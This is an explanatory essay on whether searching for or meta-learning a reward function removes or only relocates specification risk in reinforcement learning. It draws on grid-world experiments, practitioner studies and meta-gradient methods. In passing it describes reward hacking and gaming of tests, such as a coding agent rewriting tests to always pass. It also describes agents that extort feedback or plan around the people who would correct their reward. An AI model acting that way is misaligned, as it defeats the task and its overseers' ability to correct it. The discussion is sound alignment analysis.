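# Does Meta-Learning a Reward Function Remove Specification Risk or Move It?

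## Two objectives: the argument and the reply

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts on them, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over a run, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The agent gets no other description of its task, so whoever writes the reward function (the formula that produces the rewards) decides what training will push towards.

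The obvious reward is often hard to learn from. A designer who wants a chess program to win could reward it for winning, penalize it for losing, and give it nothing in between. Such a reward is sparse because it arrives only with the outcome, and a beginner that loses every game learns little from it. *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral dissertation (Sorg, 2011), uses this example and gives the usual remedy, which is to add points for taking the opponent's queen, even though capturing queens is not the designer's goal. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, usually as a weighted sum of several such terms, and can make learning much faster. OpenAI trained its agents for the video game Dota 2 on a weighted sum of game signals that expert players had helped to choose. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) recounts that a version with rewards only for winning and losing trained about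 ten times more slowly.

Every term added to a hand-written dense reward is a guess about how to do the task, and the guess may be wrong. These rewards therefore carry a lot of specification risk, which is the chance that optimising a written objective produces behaviour its designer would reject. Alternatively, the designer can write down only how they will judge the finished agent. This is the outer objective, which the literature also calls fitness, objective reward or benchmark score. An automated reward search then tries many training rewards and keeps the one whose agents score best. Whether this lowers specification risk or only moves it is disputed.

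### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the set-up its first formal statement. They took the idea from evolution, where reproductive success judges an animal but hunger and curiosity drive it. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of automated reward design, slightly simplified, the problem is

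$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

For example, a robot arm might have to pick up a cube and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. F is the outer objective, here the share of attempts that end in a proper hold, so eight out of ten gives F = 0.8. R is one candidate training reward, such as one that gives some points for reaching towards the cube, some for lifting it and some for keeping it up. The curly R is the set of candidates open to the search, perhaps every way of weighting those terms. A is the whole training procedure, including the learning algorithm, the simulator and the amount of practice, so A(R) is the arm's policy after training on R. E is an average, needed because both training and testing involve chance. "Arg max" selects the R with the highest average F, which is called R\*.

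F scores the trained arm and does not take the reward function as an input. In the 2009 formulation, it maps an agent's entire history in its environment to one number, which the designer averages over a range of environments. Sorg uses a single environment and points out that this loses no generality, since a range of environments is equivalent to one environment that starts with a random choice among them.

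In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that the best R can differ from F because the agent is limited. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead cannot account for a distant payoff, but a bonus for trying something new may lead it there when F alone would not. They conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. On this view, R compensates for the weaknesses of a particular agent, and a different agent may need a different R.

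The theory's one guarantee is that if the candidates include F itself, in the form of a reward, then training on $R^*$ scores at least as high on F as training on F directly. This follows because the maximum over a set is no lower than the value of any member. But if F is a bad measure of what the designer wants, a higher score on F does not ensure a better result for the designer.

### The argument that the risk only moves

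Critics point out that a person still writes F. Mathewson notes that rewards could evolve, as they did in animals, but an evolutionary process needs a fitness function, and for an artificial agent somebody has to supply it. People also still judge whether the resulting behaviour is good. The search cannot take over this job as well. *Subjective functions* (2025) notes that a system free to set its own standard could give every output the maximum reward, so designers of learned rewards tie them to some fixed measure of task performance. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), fitting the measure to human judgements instead of writing it out does not solve the problem, because a reward model learned from feedback is still a stand-in for what people want, and the two will differ.

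Critics conclude that the search will optimise whatever F measures, including F's mistakes, and that a better search will do so more thoroughly. An exchange from 2025 shows where people disagree about this. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose agents whose reward comes from a neural network that selects and combines signals from the world. Given the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's reported satisfaction would then tune the combination. They describe this as two-level optimisation with user feedback at the top. They expect trial and error to correct a bad reward in many cases, for example before a factory agent turns the planet into paperclips, but they concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

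Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, answers that a capable agent could raise the step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise endlessly. He pictures the lower level as a reward with a hundred adjustable coefficients and argues that every setting of them is dangerous, so choosing among the settings cleverly does not help. He thinks that treating user feedback as the agent's real objective does not solve the problem either, since the agent could extort good feedback. He writes that a learning algorithm inside the reward may change how the agent games it but does not stop the gaming.

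These are two different objections. The first is that F can be unreliable, since a person under duress can report satisfaction. The second is that the set of candidates may contain no safe R, in which case even a perfect F could only pick the least bad one. Both depend on how capable agents become. Byrnes grants that turning an agent off and editing its reward works well for now, but he expects this to fail once agents can plan around the people who would do the editing. His main disagreement with Silver and Sutton is therefore about whether people will still be able to correct F or R after a mistake becomes apparent.

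The remaining objection is that the search returns a reward that is harder to read than a hand-written one. Singh and colleagues themselves reported that the best reward need bear no direct relation to the fitness function. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), which evolved rewards for game-playing agents, describes some of them as non-obvious and unlikely to have occurred to a designer beforehand. If a person cannot tell from R what behaviour it will favour, reading R before training is not much of a safeguard. This evidence does not fully support the objection, though. People may be able to understand a reward they would not have thought of, and a table of four numbers is easier to read than a neural network.

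### The reply

Defenders can accept that a person writes F. They argue that F is easier to write than R, because a hand-written training reward has to both express what the designer wants and be something an agent can learn from. Sorg's dissertation opens with this confusion of roles. Once a search supplies the teaching signal, F only has to express what the designer wants.

That leaves the designer a good deal of freedom. F can be sparse. It can depend on a whole history and so capture things that no sum of per-step rewards expresses. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) remark that some task metrics have no such step-by-step form. F can also use information the agent lacks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for this by formally treating the designer and the agent as separate parties. For the robot arm, F could use a laboratory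 camera that measures the height of the cube, while the arm has only its own camera. F can also take a lot of computation, because the search needs it once per trained agent and not at every step, but the more computation F takes, the fewer candidates the search can try.

Defenders also hold that a search weeds out bad shaping terms. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example of such a term. An agent starts in a neutral state that has zero reward and takes a long time to leave. It then reaches a stepping stone, with a reward of −1, and then the goal, which has a large reward and sends the agent back to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait lasts a hundred steps. Doing the task properly then earns 19 in about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer tries to encourage the agent by changing the stepping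 stone's reward from −1 to 1. A full round now earns 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there for good. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst average the environment allows.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment even a slight confusion of means with ends produces the worst policy, provided the reward at the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough. Their theorem covers only this environment, though they expect the problem in many others. A reward search with the true reward as its F would train an agent on the generous version, record −1, and discard that version. A designer who trusted the bonus and looked only at the training return would see a good result.

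But selection works on what agents did in the test, and this leaves a gap. Booth and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to train the best agent they could in a small grid world, with the true task metric as the yardstick. Even so, 53% of them wrote reward functions that failed to encode the task, in the sense that the best possible policy for the reward departed significantly from what they intended. A flawed reward can survive this kind of selection if the agent never trains long enough, or well enough, to find the behaviour that the reward really favours. Put a stronger learner on the same reward and the flaw may come out. (These were people searching by hand, but nothing about an automated search closes the gap by itself.)

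A single short F is easier to audit than a dozen weighted terms whose joint effect depends on the weights. The standard example is Go, where DeepMind's reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Even this short objective contains a choice. Mathewson points out that human rule sets differ slightly on when a game of Go is over and who has won, so the programmers had to adopt one that a computer could score. Still, this choice matters only in rare positions, and anyone who reads the rules can find it. The same can't be said of the relative weights in the Dota 2 reward.

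### Four places where error can sit

R and F are meant to differ, so a mismatch between them is not in itself a fault. The faults that matter can arise in four places.

*Between F and what the designer wants.* *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that a designer's preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer rewards arrival and punishes crashes. The car drives on the hard shoulder because the reward doesn't penalise it. Sorg then sets the problem aside and assumes that designers know their own preferences. The formal theory of optimal rewards therefore leaves out the step where critics see the danger. An agent's score can't reveal an error in F, because F defines the score. To find one, someone has to think harder about F or watch what the agents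 do.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers choose a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward may lead to unwanted behaviour in other scenarios, such as on a new type of terrain. The same is true of a reward chosen by a search. Such a reward may also depend on the learner used in the search. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by the task scores of the resulting agents. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones, so there is little reason to expect that a reward chosen under one training procedure will be good under another.

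One gap is between the R that the search finds and $R^*$, the best R for F. Designers will not find $R^*$ exactly, as Sorg says explicitly. Trying every candidate is feasible only for tiny sets, and methods that improve the reward step by step can stop at a local optimum. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) takes the outer objective to be non-convex, which means that such optima may exist. This error mainly lowers the score on F. It is the easiest of the gaps to notice, at least when there is a hand-written reward to compare with, and probably the least dangerous.

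*Between R and what the trained policy pursues.* An agent can learn the wrong aim even from a correct reward. Byrnes distinguishes this failure, often called goal misgeneralisation, from one in which the reward function itself rewards behaviour the programmer does not want. An example of the latter is a coding agent that earns points for passing tests and replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns an aim that matches the reward during training but departs from it in new situations. Byrnes attributes this to the way many agents plan, using a learned estimate of future reward rather than the reward itself. He compares this to how many people refuse an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would rate very highly, because they act on a learned sense of what is good for them.

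The remedies differ, since rewriting the reward does not fix a policy that generalised badly from a correct reward. The two-level set-up offers some protection against this failure. Because F scores the trained policy, the search will select against an R that regularly produces policies with the wrong aim, as long as that aim shows up in the tests. A wrong aim that appears only after deployment does not affect the search.

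### What would count as removing the risk

Meta-learning should be compared with hand design as people practise it, which is already a search. Of 24 expert practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. They proposed a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and revised the reward. Hand design therefore has an outer objective too, partly in the designer's head. Automation tries many more candidates and removes the person who looks at the results. A designer who watches the arm fling the cube at the ceiling can reject the reward for a reason they never wrote down, which an automated search with a success rate as its F cannot do.

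Reward search removes specification risk if, for the same task and the same checking effort, the finished agent is less likely to behave in ways its designer would reject. This could happen because F contains fewer mistakes than a dense reward would, or because its mistakes are easier to catch and are caught before use. The risk has moved if the chance of a bad outcome stays about the same but the error responsible is now in F, or in the choice of test environments, rather than in a shaping term. Moving the risk can also make matters worse if the error ends up where nobody can look for it.

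For any particular system, then, the things to find out are these:

- What was F, who wrote it, and what did it leave out that the designer cared about?
- How far did the environments and the learner of the search resemble those of actual use?
- How good was the R that came out, measured against F itself or a hand-written reward?
- Did the trained policy pursue what R rewarded, including in situations the search never tried?
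- Could anyone have seen the error beforehand, and would they have seen it by reading F, by reading R, or only by watching the agent?

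## Grid-world foragers: a one-line objective and the rewards found for it

Possible errors are easiest to locate in a system small enough to write out in full. In the 2009 experiments by Singh and colleagues, F is one line, R is four numbers, and the world has 36 squares.

### The Hungry-Thirsty world

Barriers divide the 6 by 6 grid into four rooms connected by gaps. One corner has food and another has water, and neither runs out. The two corners are chosen at random for each simulated lifetime, giving twelve possible layouts, and stay fixed until it ends. At every step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for a single step. Drinking relieves thirst for about ten steps on average, because thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

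F gives one point for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and nothing for drinking. The agent still needs water to score well, because it can't eat while thirsty. It has to drink, walk to the food, eat until it is thirsty again, and walk back to the water.

The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a state s and an action a. Here the state is the agent's position plus whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in state s, and the agent corrects it after each step:

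$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

In this formula, r is the training reward for the step, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and sometimes a random one. F is not in the formula, so it affects the agent only through the choice of R.

The candidate rewards ignored position. Each one assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. For every candidate they simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps in random layouts and averaged the fitness. They also let each candidate use whichever learning rate and exploration rate suited it best, from a coarse grid of settings. This reward won:

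| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that translates F literally, positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect the reason is exploration. The agent's estimates start near zero, and as long as every step earns zero, no action looks better than another. If each hungry step earns a small negative reward, the estimates for actions the agent has tried fall below those for actions it hasn't, so it tries the others. The negative values in the winning reward therefore help the agent explore and have little to do with what the designer wants.

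Rewards with two free values, one for hungry and one for not hungry, did better than the literal translation. Many of the four-number rewards beat the best of these, and all of those that did penalised thirst. The size of the penalty is the gap between the two entries in the top row, which is 0.04 for the winner. Fitness peaked at that value, and only a narrow band of penalties around it did better than no penalty. Some rewards that penalised thirst more heavily kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but their agents scored badly because they didn't eat often enough.

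The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 candidate rewards gave a smaller penalty for the moment of opening a box (−0.01) than for other hungry moments (−0.05). Agents trained on it practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, and ate at close to their full rate as soon as food appeared. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller account by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, adds that other rewards kept both boxes open even more often, but the agents ate less. Those rewards scored lower on F, so they were not selected.

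### Predicting the behaviour from the four numbers

Someone who saw only the winning table might wrongly expect the agent to try to be thirsty while full, because the table's oddest entry gives 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry, twice the reward for being neither. The agent can't do this because it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and whether thirst returns on that same step is luck. The entry is therefore harmless, but a reader needs to know the rules of the world to see that.

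A more serious worry is that the agent might stay at the water, where the penalty is only 0.01 per step. In the worst layout, by Booth and colleagues' count, the food is 16 steps from the water. An agent that sets out has less than one chance in five of arriving before thirst returns (0.9 to the power 16 is about 0.19). If it turns back whenever it gets thirsty and every move succeeds, its reward averages about 0.03 per step over many trips, ignoring discounting. This is a little better than −0.01, so the reward favours commuting between water and food even in this layout.

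The margin is small, though. If the entry for being hungry and thirsty were −0.2 instead of −0.05, the same trips would average about −0.045 per step, and the agent would do better by never leaving the water. When the food is at its nearest, five steps away, the agent should still travel between food and water. Changing this one number would therefore produce the failure that Singh and colleagues saw, but only in some layouts.

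A patient reader who knew the rules could have predicted the commuting, but it is hard to see how anyone could have known that a gap of 0.04 would work best. An agent that maximised its reward perfectly would commute under a range of gaps, so the narrow peak must come from how Q-learning learns, which the table doesn't describe.

There is some evidence on how well practitioners read such tables. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 of them to choose between ready-made rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty world. In one condition the participants saw only the rewards. In another they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with a person's ranking of sample behaviours:

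$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs of behaviours that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. With 15 pairs, 12 agreements, 3 disagreements and no ties, the score is 9/15, or 0.6. Participants were 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good agents when they saw the score than when they had only the rewards. Eleven people is a small sample, but reading the reward was clearly not enough for them, even in a world this simple.

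### Practitioners write the same four numbers

Booth and colleagues used this same world, with some changes, in the study where 53% of practitioners wrote a reward that failed to encode the task. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and F counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 by 6 grid, so the remaining 18 got a 4 by 4 grid. The reward was again four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, so participants chose from the same kind of set that the 2009 search covered.

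The 30 participants came from four American research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were doctoral students, 5 were research master's students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. All had used or studied reinforcement learning, though some were arguably not experts. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their agent ranked in the top ten on F.

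Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing a near-optimal policy for it in each layout and comparing that policy's score on F with the score of a policy optimised directly for F. A reward passed only if the scores matched in every layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward was −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1.0 for being neither. These values sensibly rank the worst condition lowest and the best highest, but an agent can still earn about 0.5 per step by staying at the water and drinking. On the smaller grid, the food may be three steps away, in which case commuting between food and water earns about 0.62 per step (by the same rough calculation as before), so the agent will commute.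 If the food is nine steps away, commuting earns about 0.39, so the agent will stay at the water and never eat. Booth and colleagues report this pattern for the reward.

The participants' spoken comments help explain such mistakes. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked the four conditions from worst to best and turned the ranking into numbers. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, so that a small reward the agent can collect forever may outweigh a large one it has to walk to. Almost all (97%) added terms beyond F, even though every available algorithm could learn from F alone.

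Booth and colleagues also found that participants often overfitted their rewards, choosing one that suited the learning algorithm they used but did worse than an alternative with others. To test for this, they retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. They counted a final choice as overfitted if one of the participant's earlier rewards beat it by a set margin on at least one algorithm. They found overfitting in 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid at least in the easy layouts. The margin was 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four fed steps per 200-step episode, so some of the 15 may have lost little, but others lost nearly everything. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031 with it.

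This study compares the two kinds of specification more directly than any other, and its results support the defenders of reward search. Every participant could see the correct F. Using F itself as the reward (0 when hungry, 1 when not) would have passed the validity test by definition. The errors came from the extra terms participants added, even in a world with only four numbers to set, and most participants did not notice them. By the arithmetic above, the 2009 winner would avoid the most common error, since it favours commuting even in the farthest layout.

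But part of the search's advantage is that it ran more tests. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and each training run drew a new layout, so someone who trained three or four agents saw at most a third of the twelve layouts. The 2009 search averaged each candidate over many lifetimes. An automated search limited to four runs might well have kept the reward that works when the food is near. The study is also limited, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, because the world came with a true measure of success, and specifying that measure is a hard problem in many tasks. The study therefore shows how much risk a dense reward adds when F contains no error, but not how often people get F wrong.

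People can also design rewards by hand with better tools than these participants had. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. An expert had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All 11 practitioners could check, pair by pair, whether their weights gave the higher return to the expert's choice, and six also saw the overall agreement score defined above. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of test runs on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

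These groups are tiny, and the 20% figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. If the effect is real, it suggests that people write better rewards when they can check them against judged examples as they work. The score serves as an outer objective here, though the expert supplied it as choices between clips instead of a formula, and computing it does not require training an agent. Participants still made many changes to their weights, averaging 44 with the score and 50 without it.

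### Rewards that make up for one agent's limits

Booth and colleagues also searched 5,196 rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty world. With Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward gave −0.05 for both hungry conditions and 0.5 for both non-hungry conditions. This reward ignores thirst and is F rescaled and shifted down slightly. The search excluded the best reward from 2009 because −0.01 was not a permitted value, but it included rewards with a thirst penalty of 0.05, which performed worse than the reward that ignored thirst.

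Plain F was the best of the 107 practitioner-written rewards in the test with two other learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. Agents trained on another of those rewards averaged about 46 fed steps per episode with a third algorithm, DDQN, but only about one fed step in every 47 episodes with A2C. The thirst penalty that looked essential in 2009 seems to have fixed a problem specific to one learner in one set-up.

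Sorg and colleagues had already explained in 2010 why this should happen and measured it. Their first experiment used a 3 by 3 grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. F is the average number of worms eaten per step. The agent learns a model of the world by counting what followed each action and plans by adding up the rewards it expects over the next d steps, with d varied from 0 to 9.

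The candidate rewards had two terms:

$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

The feature φ_E is 1 just after the agent has eaten and 0 otherwise. The count c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The second term therefore rewards actions the agent hasn't taken recently in the current state, by up to β_c for those it hasn't taken in a long time. Setting β_E to 1 and β_c to 0 gives F.

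At depth 0 the agent acts at random, so the choice of reward makes no difference. The agent must plan at least eight steps ahead to foresee a meal from every square, and at depth 8 and above the searched reward gained nothing over F. At depths 1 to 7, the gain was large because the novelty term made the agent explore the corridors when no food was within its planning depth. In some cases, an agent with the searched reward did as well as an agent with F that planned two steps further ahead.

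In the second experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and could not remember which corridors it had just checked.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on F | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 |
| Acting at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| Trained on the searched reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 |
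| Unbounded: remembers which corridors it has checked | – | – | 0.1153 |

Trained on F, the agent ate one or two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. Singh and colleagues trace this to the model, which predicts food where the agent has found it before. After a meal, the agent keeps looking where it last ate, the one place the next worm cannot be. F was correct throughout, but the agent could not make use of it. With the searched reward, the agent scored about 65% as much as an agent with a proper memory.

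Novelty gets almost seven times the weight of eating because this agent needs a strong incentive to leave a corridor. A reader who took the searched reward R for a statement of the designer's aims would wrongly conclude that the designer wanted an explorer and considered the worms secondary.

In another of Sorg's experiments, the reward found by search reversed the designer's preference. The agent can eat bait, worth 0.04 to the designer, or use it to catch a fish, worth 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit, and the best reward gave a large positive value to bait and a large negative value to fish. At a lifetime of 26,000 steps, the signs switched. An agent that explored more randomly found fishing harder to learn, and the signs switched at a longer lifetime.

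A searched reward can be wrong when it is reused for a longer run. The reward for 25,000 steps is right for an agent that stops at 25,000 steps. If the same agent keeps running, it continues to eat bait, and an agent with the other reward overtakes it. F is the same in both cases and contains no mistake, so someone who knew only F and R could not find the error.

Searched rewards can transfer well, however. Sorg and colleagues also gave one agent a model of the world that was wrong in certain places, and searched for rewards in two environments. In one, the agent could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. In the other, a fan blew it away from the worm. Both searches produced nearly the same reward, with a heavy penalty for places where the model predicts badly. The reward from the dark room scored 0.0782 in the windy world, against 0.0806 for the windy world's own reward and 0.0335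 for F. The environment had changed, but the agent and its weakness were much the same. This is encouraging for designers who move the same agent to a related task, but it doesn't show that a reward will still work after the agent is upgraded.

### What a stronger agent changes

Sorg's dissertation supported the conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a separate reward with an argument from definitions. If the designer could choose among all possible rules for turning histories into actions, the best rule for F would be among them, and no other reward could improve on it. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists this as an established result. Whether an agent counts as unlimited depends on the task, so a real agent can meet the condition. In the three corridors, a planner that looks eight steps ahead already does.

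A reward found for a weak agent may therefore be dangerous in a strong one. Sorg and colleagues' last experiment gives an example that they don't discuss. It uses the acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that hangs from a pivot and has a motor only at its middle joint. The task is to swing the tip above a line in as few steps as possible. The best reward in the search was roughly h − 0.1 per step, where h is the tip's height on a scale from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. This reward helped the learner finish sooner at all but the coarsest setting of its value estimates.

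But the attempt ends when the arm reaches the line, and so do the rewards. In principle, an arm that held its tip just under the line would collect almost 0.4 per step indefinitely and never finish, which is the worst possible result under F. The Q-learning agent didn't do this, and the motor may be too weak for it, but a better controller on a stronger arm might. This is the stepping-stone problem of Marklund and colleagues again, in a reward that an automated search selected for its good scores on the correct F. Reading R would help in this case, since the formula is short and the danger is easy to see.

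A designer with a stronger agent can avoid this by repeating the search, but that takes more computation. Bratman and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments did not count the computation used to find the reward. They ask when it is better to use part of a fixed computing budget to search for a reward than to use all of it for better planning with F. In their tests on small grid worlds and the board game Othello, splitting the budget worked better. But as the agent's abilities approach what the task requires, the search helps less, and at some point the designer may as well train on F directly.

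The other consequence is that F then has to include everything the designer wants. Suppose the food in the Hungry-Thirsty world could run out and the designer wanted it to last, but F still gave one point per fed step. A weak agent trained on the literal F would hardly eat, so nobody would notice the omission. A reward search would look for the four numbers in R that led the agent to empty the store fastest. A strong agent trained on F alone would empty it just as well without the search. Reading R would not help the designer in either case, because the mistake is in F, which rewards being fed but leaves out the size of the store.

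## Neural rewards learned by gradient, and how far they can be read

Singh and colleagues could try 3,240 rewards one by one because each consisted of only four numbers. A neural network that turns a video-game screen into a reward can have more than a million adjustable weights, too many to try every combination. A gradient method calculates whether to increase or decrease each weight to raise F, changes all of them slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. This lets reward search handle much harder tasks, but the reward it finds is no longer a table or a short formula.

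### Carrying the score back to the reward

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) presents such a method for agents whose policy is also a neural network. After each stretch of play, the agent adjusts its policy weights, θ, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. F is the task's own reward, such as the score in a game, added up over an episode. A second network, with weights η, produces an extra reward at every step. The agent trains on the task reward plus λ times the extra reward, where λ is a small constant.

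Two updates alternate:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}(\theta,\eta)$$

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta'}F(\theta')\,\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

J_train is the policy's return on the training reward, and α and β are step sizes. The first line is ordinary learning. In the second, the new policy is evaluated on F, and the chain rule applies because η affects F only through the policy. The meta-gradient is the product of how sensitive F is to changes in the new policy and how sensitive the new policy is to changes in the reward.

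Suppose an agent has a single decision, left or right, and the designer wants it to go right, so F is the probability p of going right. The policy has one weight, θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so at θ = 0 the agent goes right half the time. The training reward is η for going right and 0 for going left. η starts at −0.5, which wrongly penalizes going right, and both step sizes are 4.

1. The agent's expected training reward is pη, and its slope in θ is p(1 − p)η = 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125. The learning step moves θ to −0.5, and p drops to 0.38.
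2. At the new policy, the slope of F is p(1 − p), or about 0.235.
3. A slightly higher η would have raised the new θ by 4 × 0.25 = 1 times as much.
4. The meta-gradient is 0.235 × 1, so η moves to −0.5 + 4 × 0.235 = 0.44.

The reward is now higher for going right, and the agent's next learning step raises p back to 0.48. But if the designer had mistakenly made F score going left, the slope in the second step would have been −0.235. The same arithmetic would then have moved η to −1.44 and strengthened the wrong habit.

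The real method estimates these slopes from samples of play. Scoring the new policy properly would take a fresh episode, so Zheng and colleagues reuse the old one and give more weight to actions that the new policy is more likely to take. A bigger limitation is that the meta-gradient covers only one learning step, so it doesn't account for benefits or harm that a reward produces a thousand steps later. The reward also changes along with the policy, so the network left at the end of a run is not the one that trained the agent at the beginning.

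Later work tries to judge a reward by the policy at the end of training. Differentiating through all of training usually requires second derivatives of the policy's objective, which are impractical for large networks. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* avoids them by adding a bonus for randomness to the policy's training objective. The best policy for such an objective has a known form. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ sets the randomness. To reach an error of ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier method. In principle, a search like this could reject a reward whose flaw appears only in a fully trained agent, if the policy is trained close enough to the best one for the flaw to appear.

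### Atari games and walking robots

Zheng and colleagues tested their 2018 method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The learning algorithm performed better with the learned reward than without it in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. The learned reward also beat a bonus of 0.01 for every step the agent stayed alive, except in Space Invaders and Asterix. These comparisons somewhat favor the method, because Zheng and colleagues picked the best of 24 settings for each game but tuned the survival bonus on only two.

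They also trained agents with five simulated walking bodies, giving the task reward only every 20 steps to make learning harder. Adding the learned reward improved performance for four bodies and worsened it for the fifth, the four-legged Ant. When agents trained on the learned reward alone, three bodies did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The learned reward was therefore largely enough to train an agent by itself. But an agent trained this way no longer has the task reward to correct it if the learned reward is wrong.

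In the Atari runs, Zheng and colleagues followed common practice and computed F from changes in game score clipped to between −1 and 1, so an event worth 10 points counted the same as one worth 1,000. An agent that collected many small prizes could therefore do well on F but have a low game score. The published results use real scores, so a serious mismatch would probably have been noticeable. Readers can also find this discrepancy in one line of the set-up, without looking inside the reward network.

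The network itself has about 1.7 million weights, judging by the layer sizes in the paper. To see what it had learned, Zheng and colleagues let trained agents play for 100,000 steps and plotted the extra reward for each action. For most actions the reward varied widely, so it depended on the situation and not just on the action. Agents also tended to choose the actions with higher average rewards. The plots don't show which situations earn a high reward, so they would not help someone predict how an agent will play.

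### Rewards for a whole lifetime

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the short-sighted F with one that counts all the task reward an agent collects from its random starting policy to the end of training:

$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\mathcal{T}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

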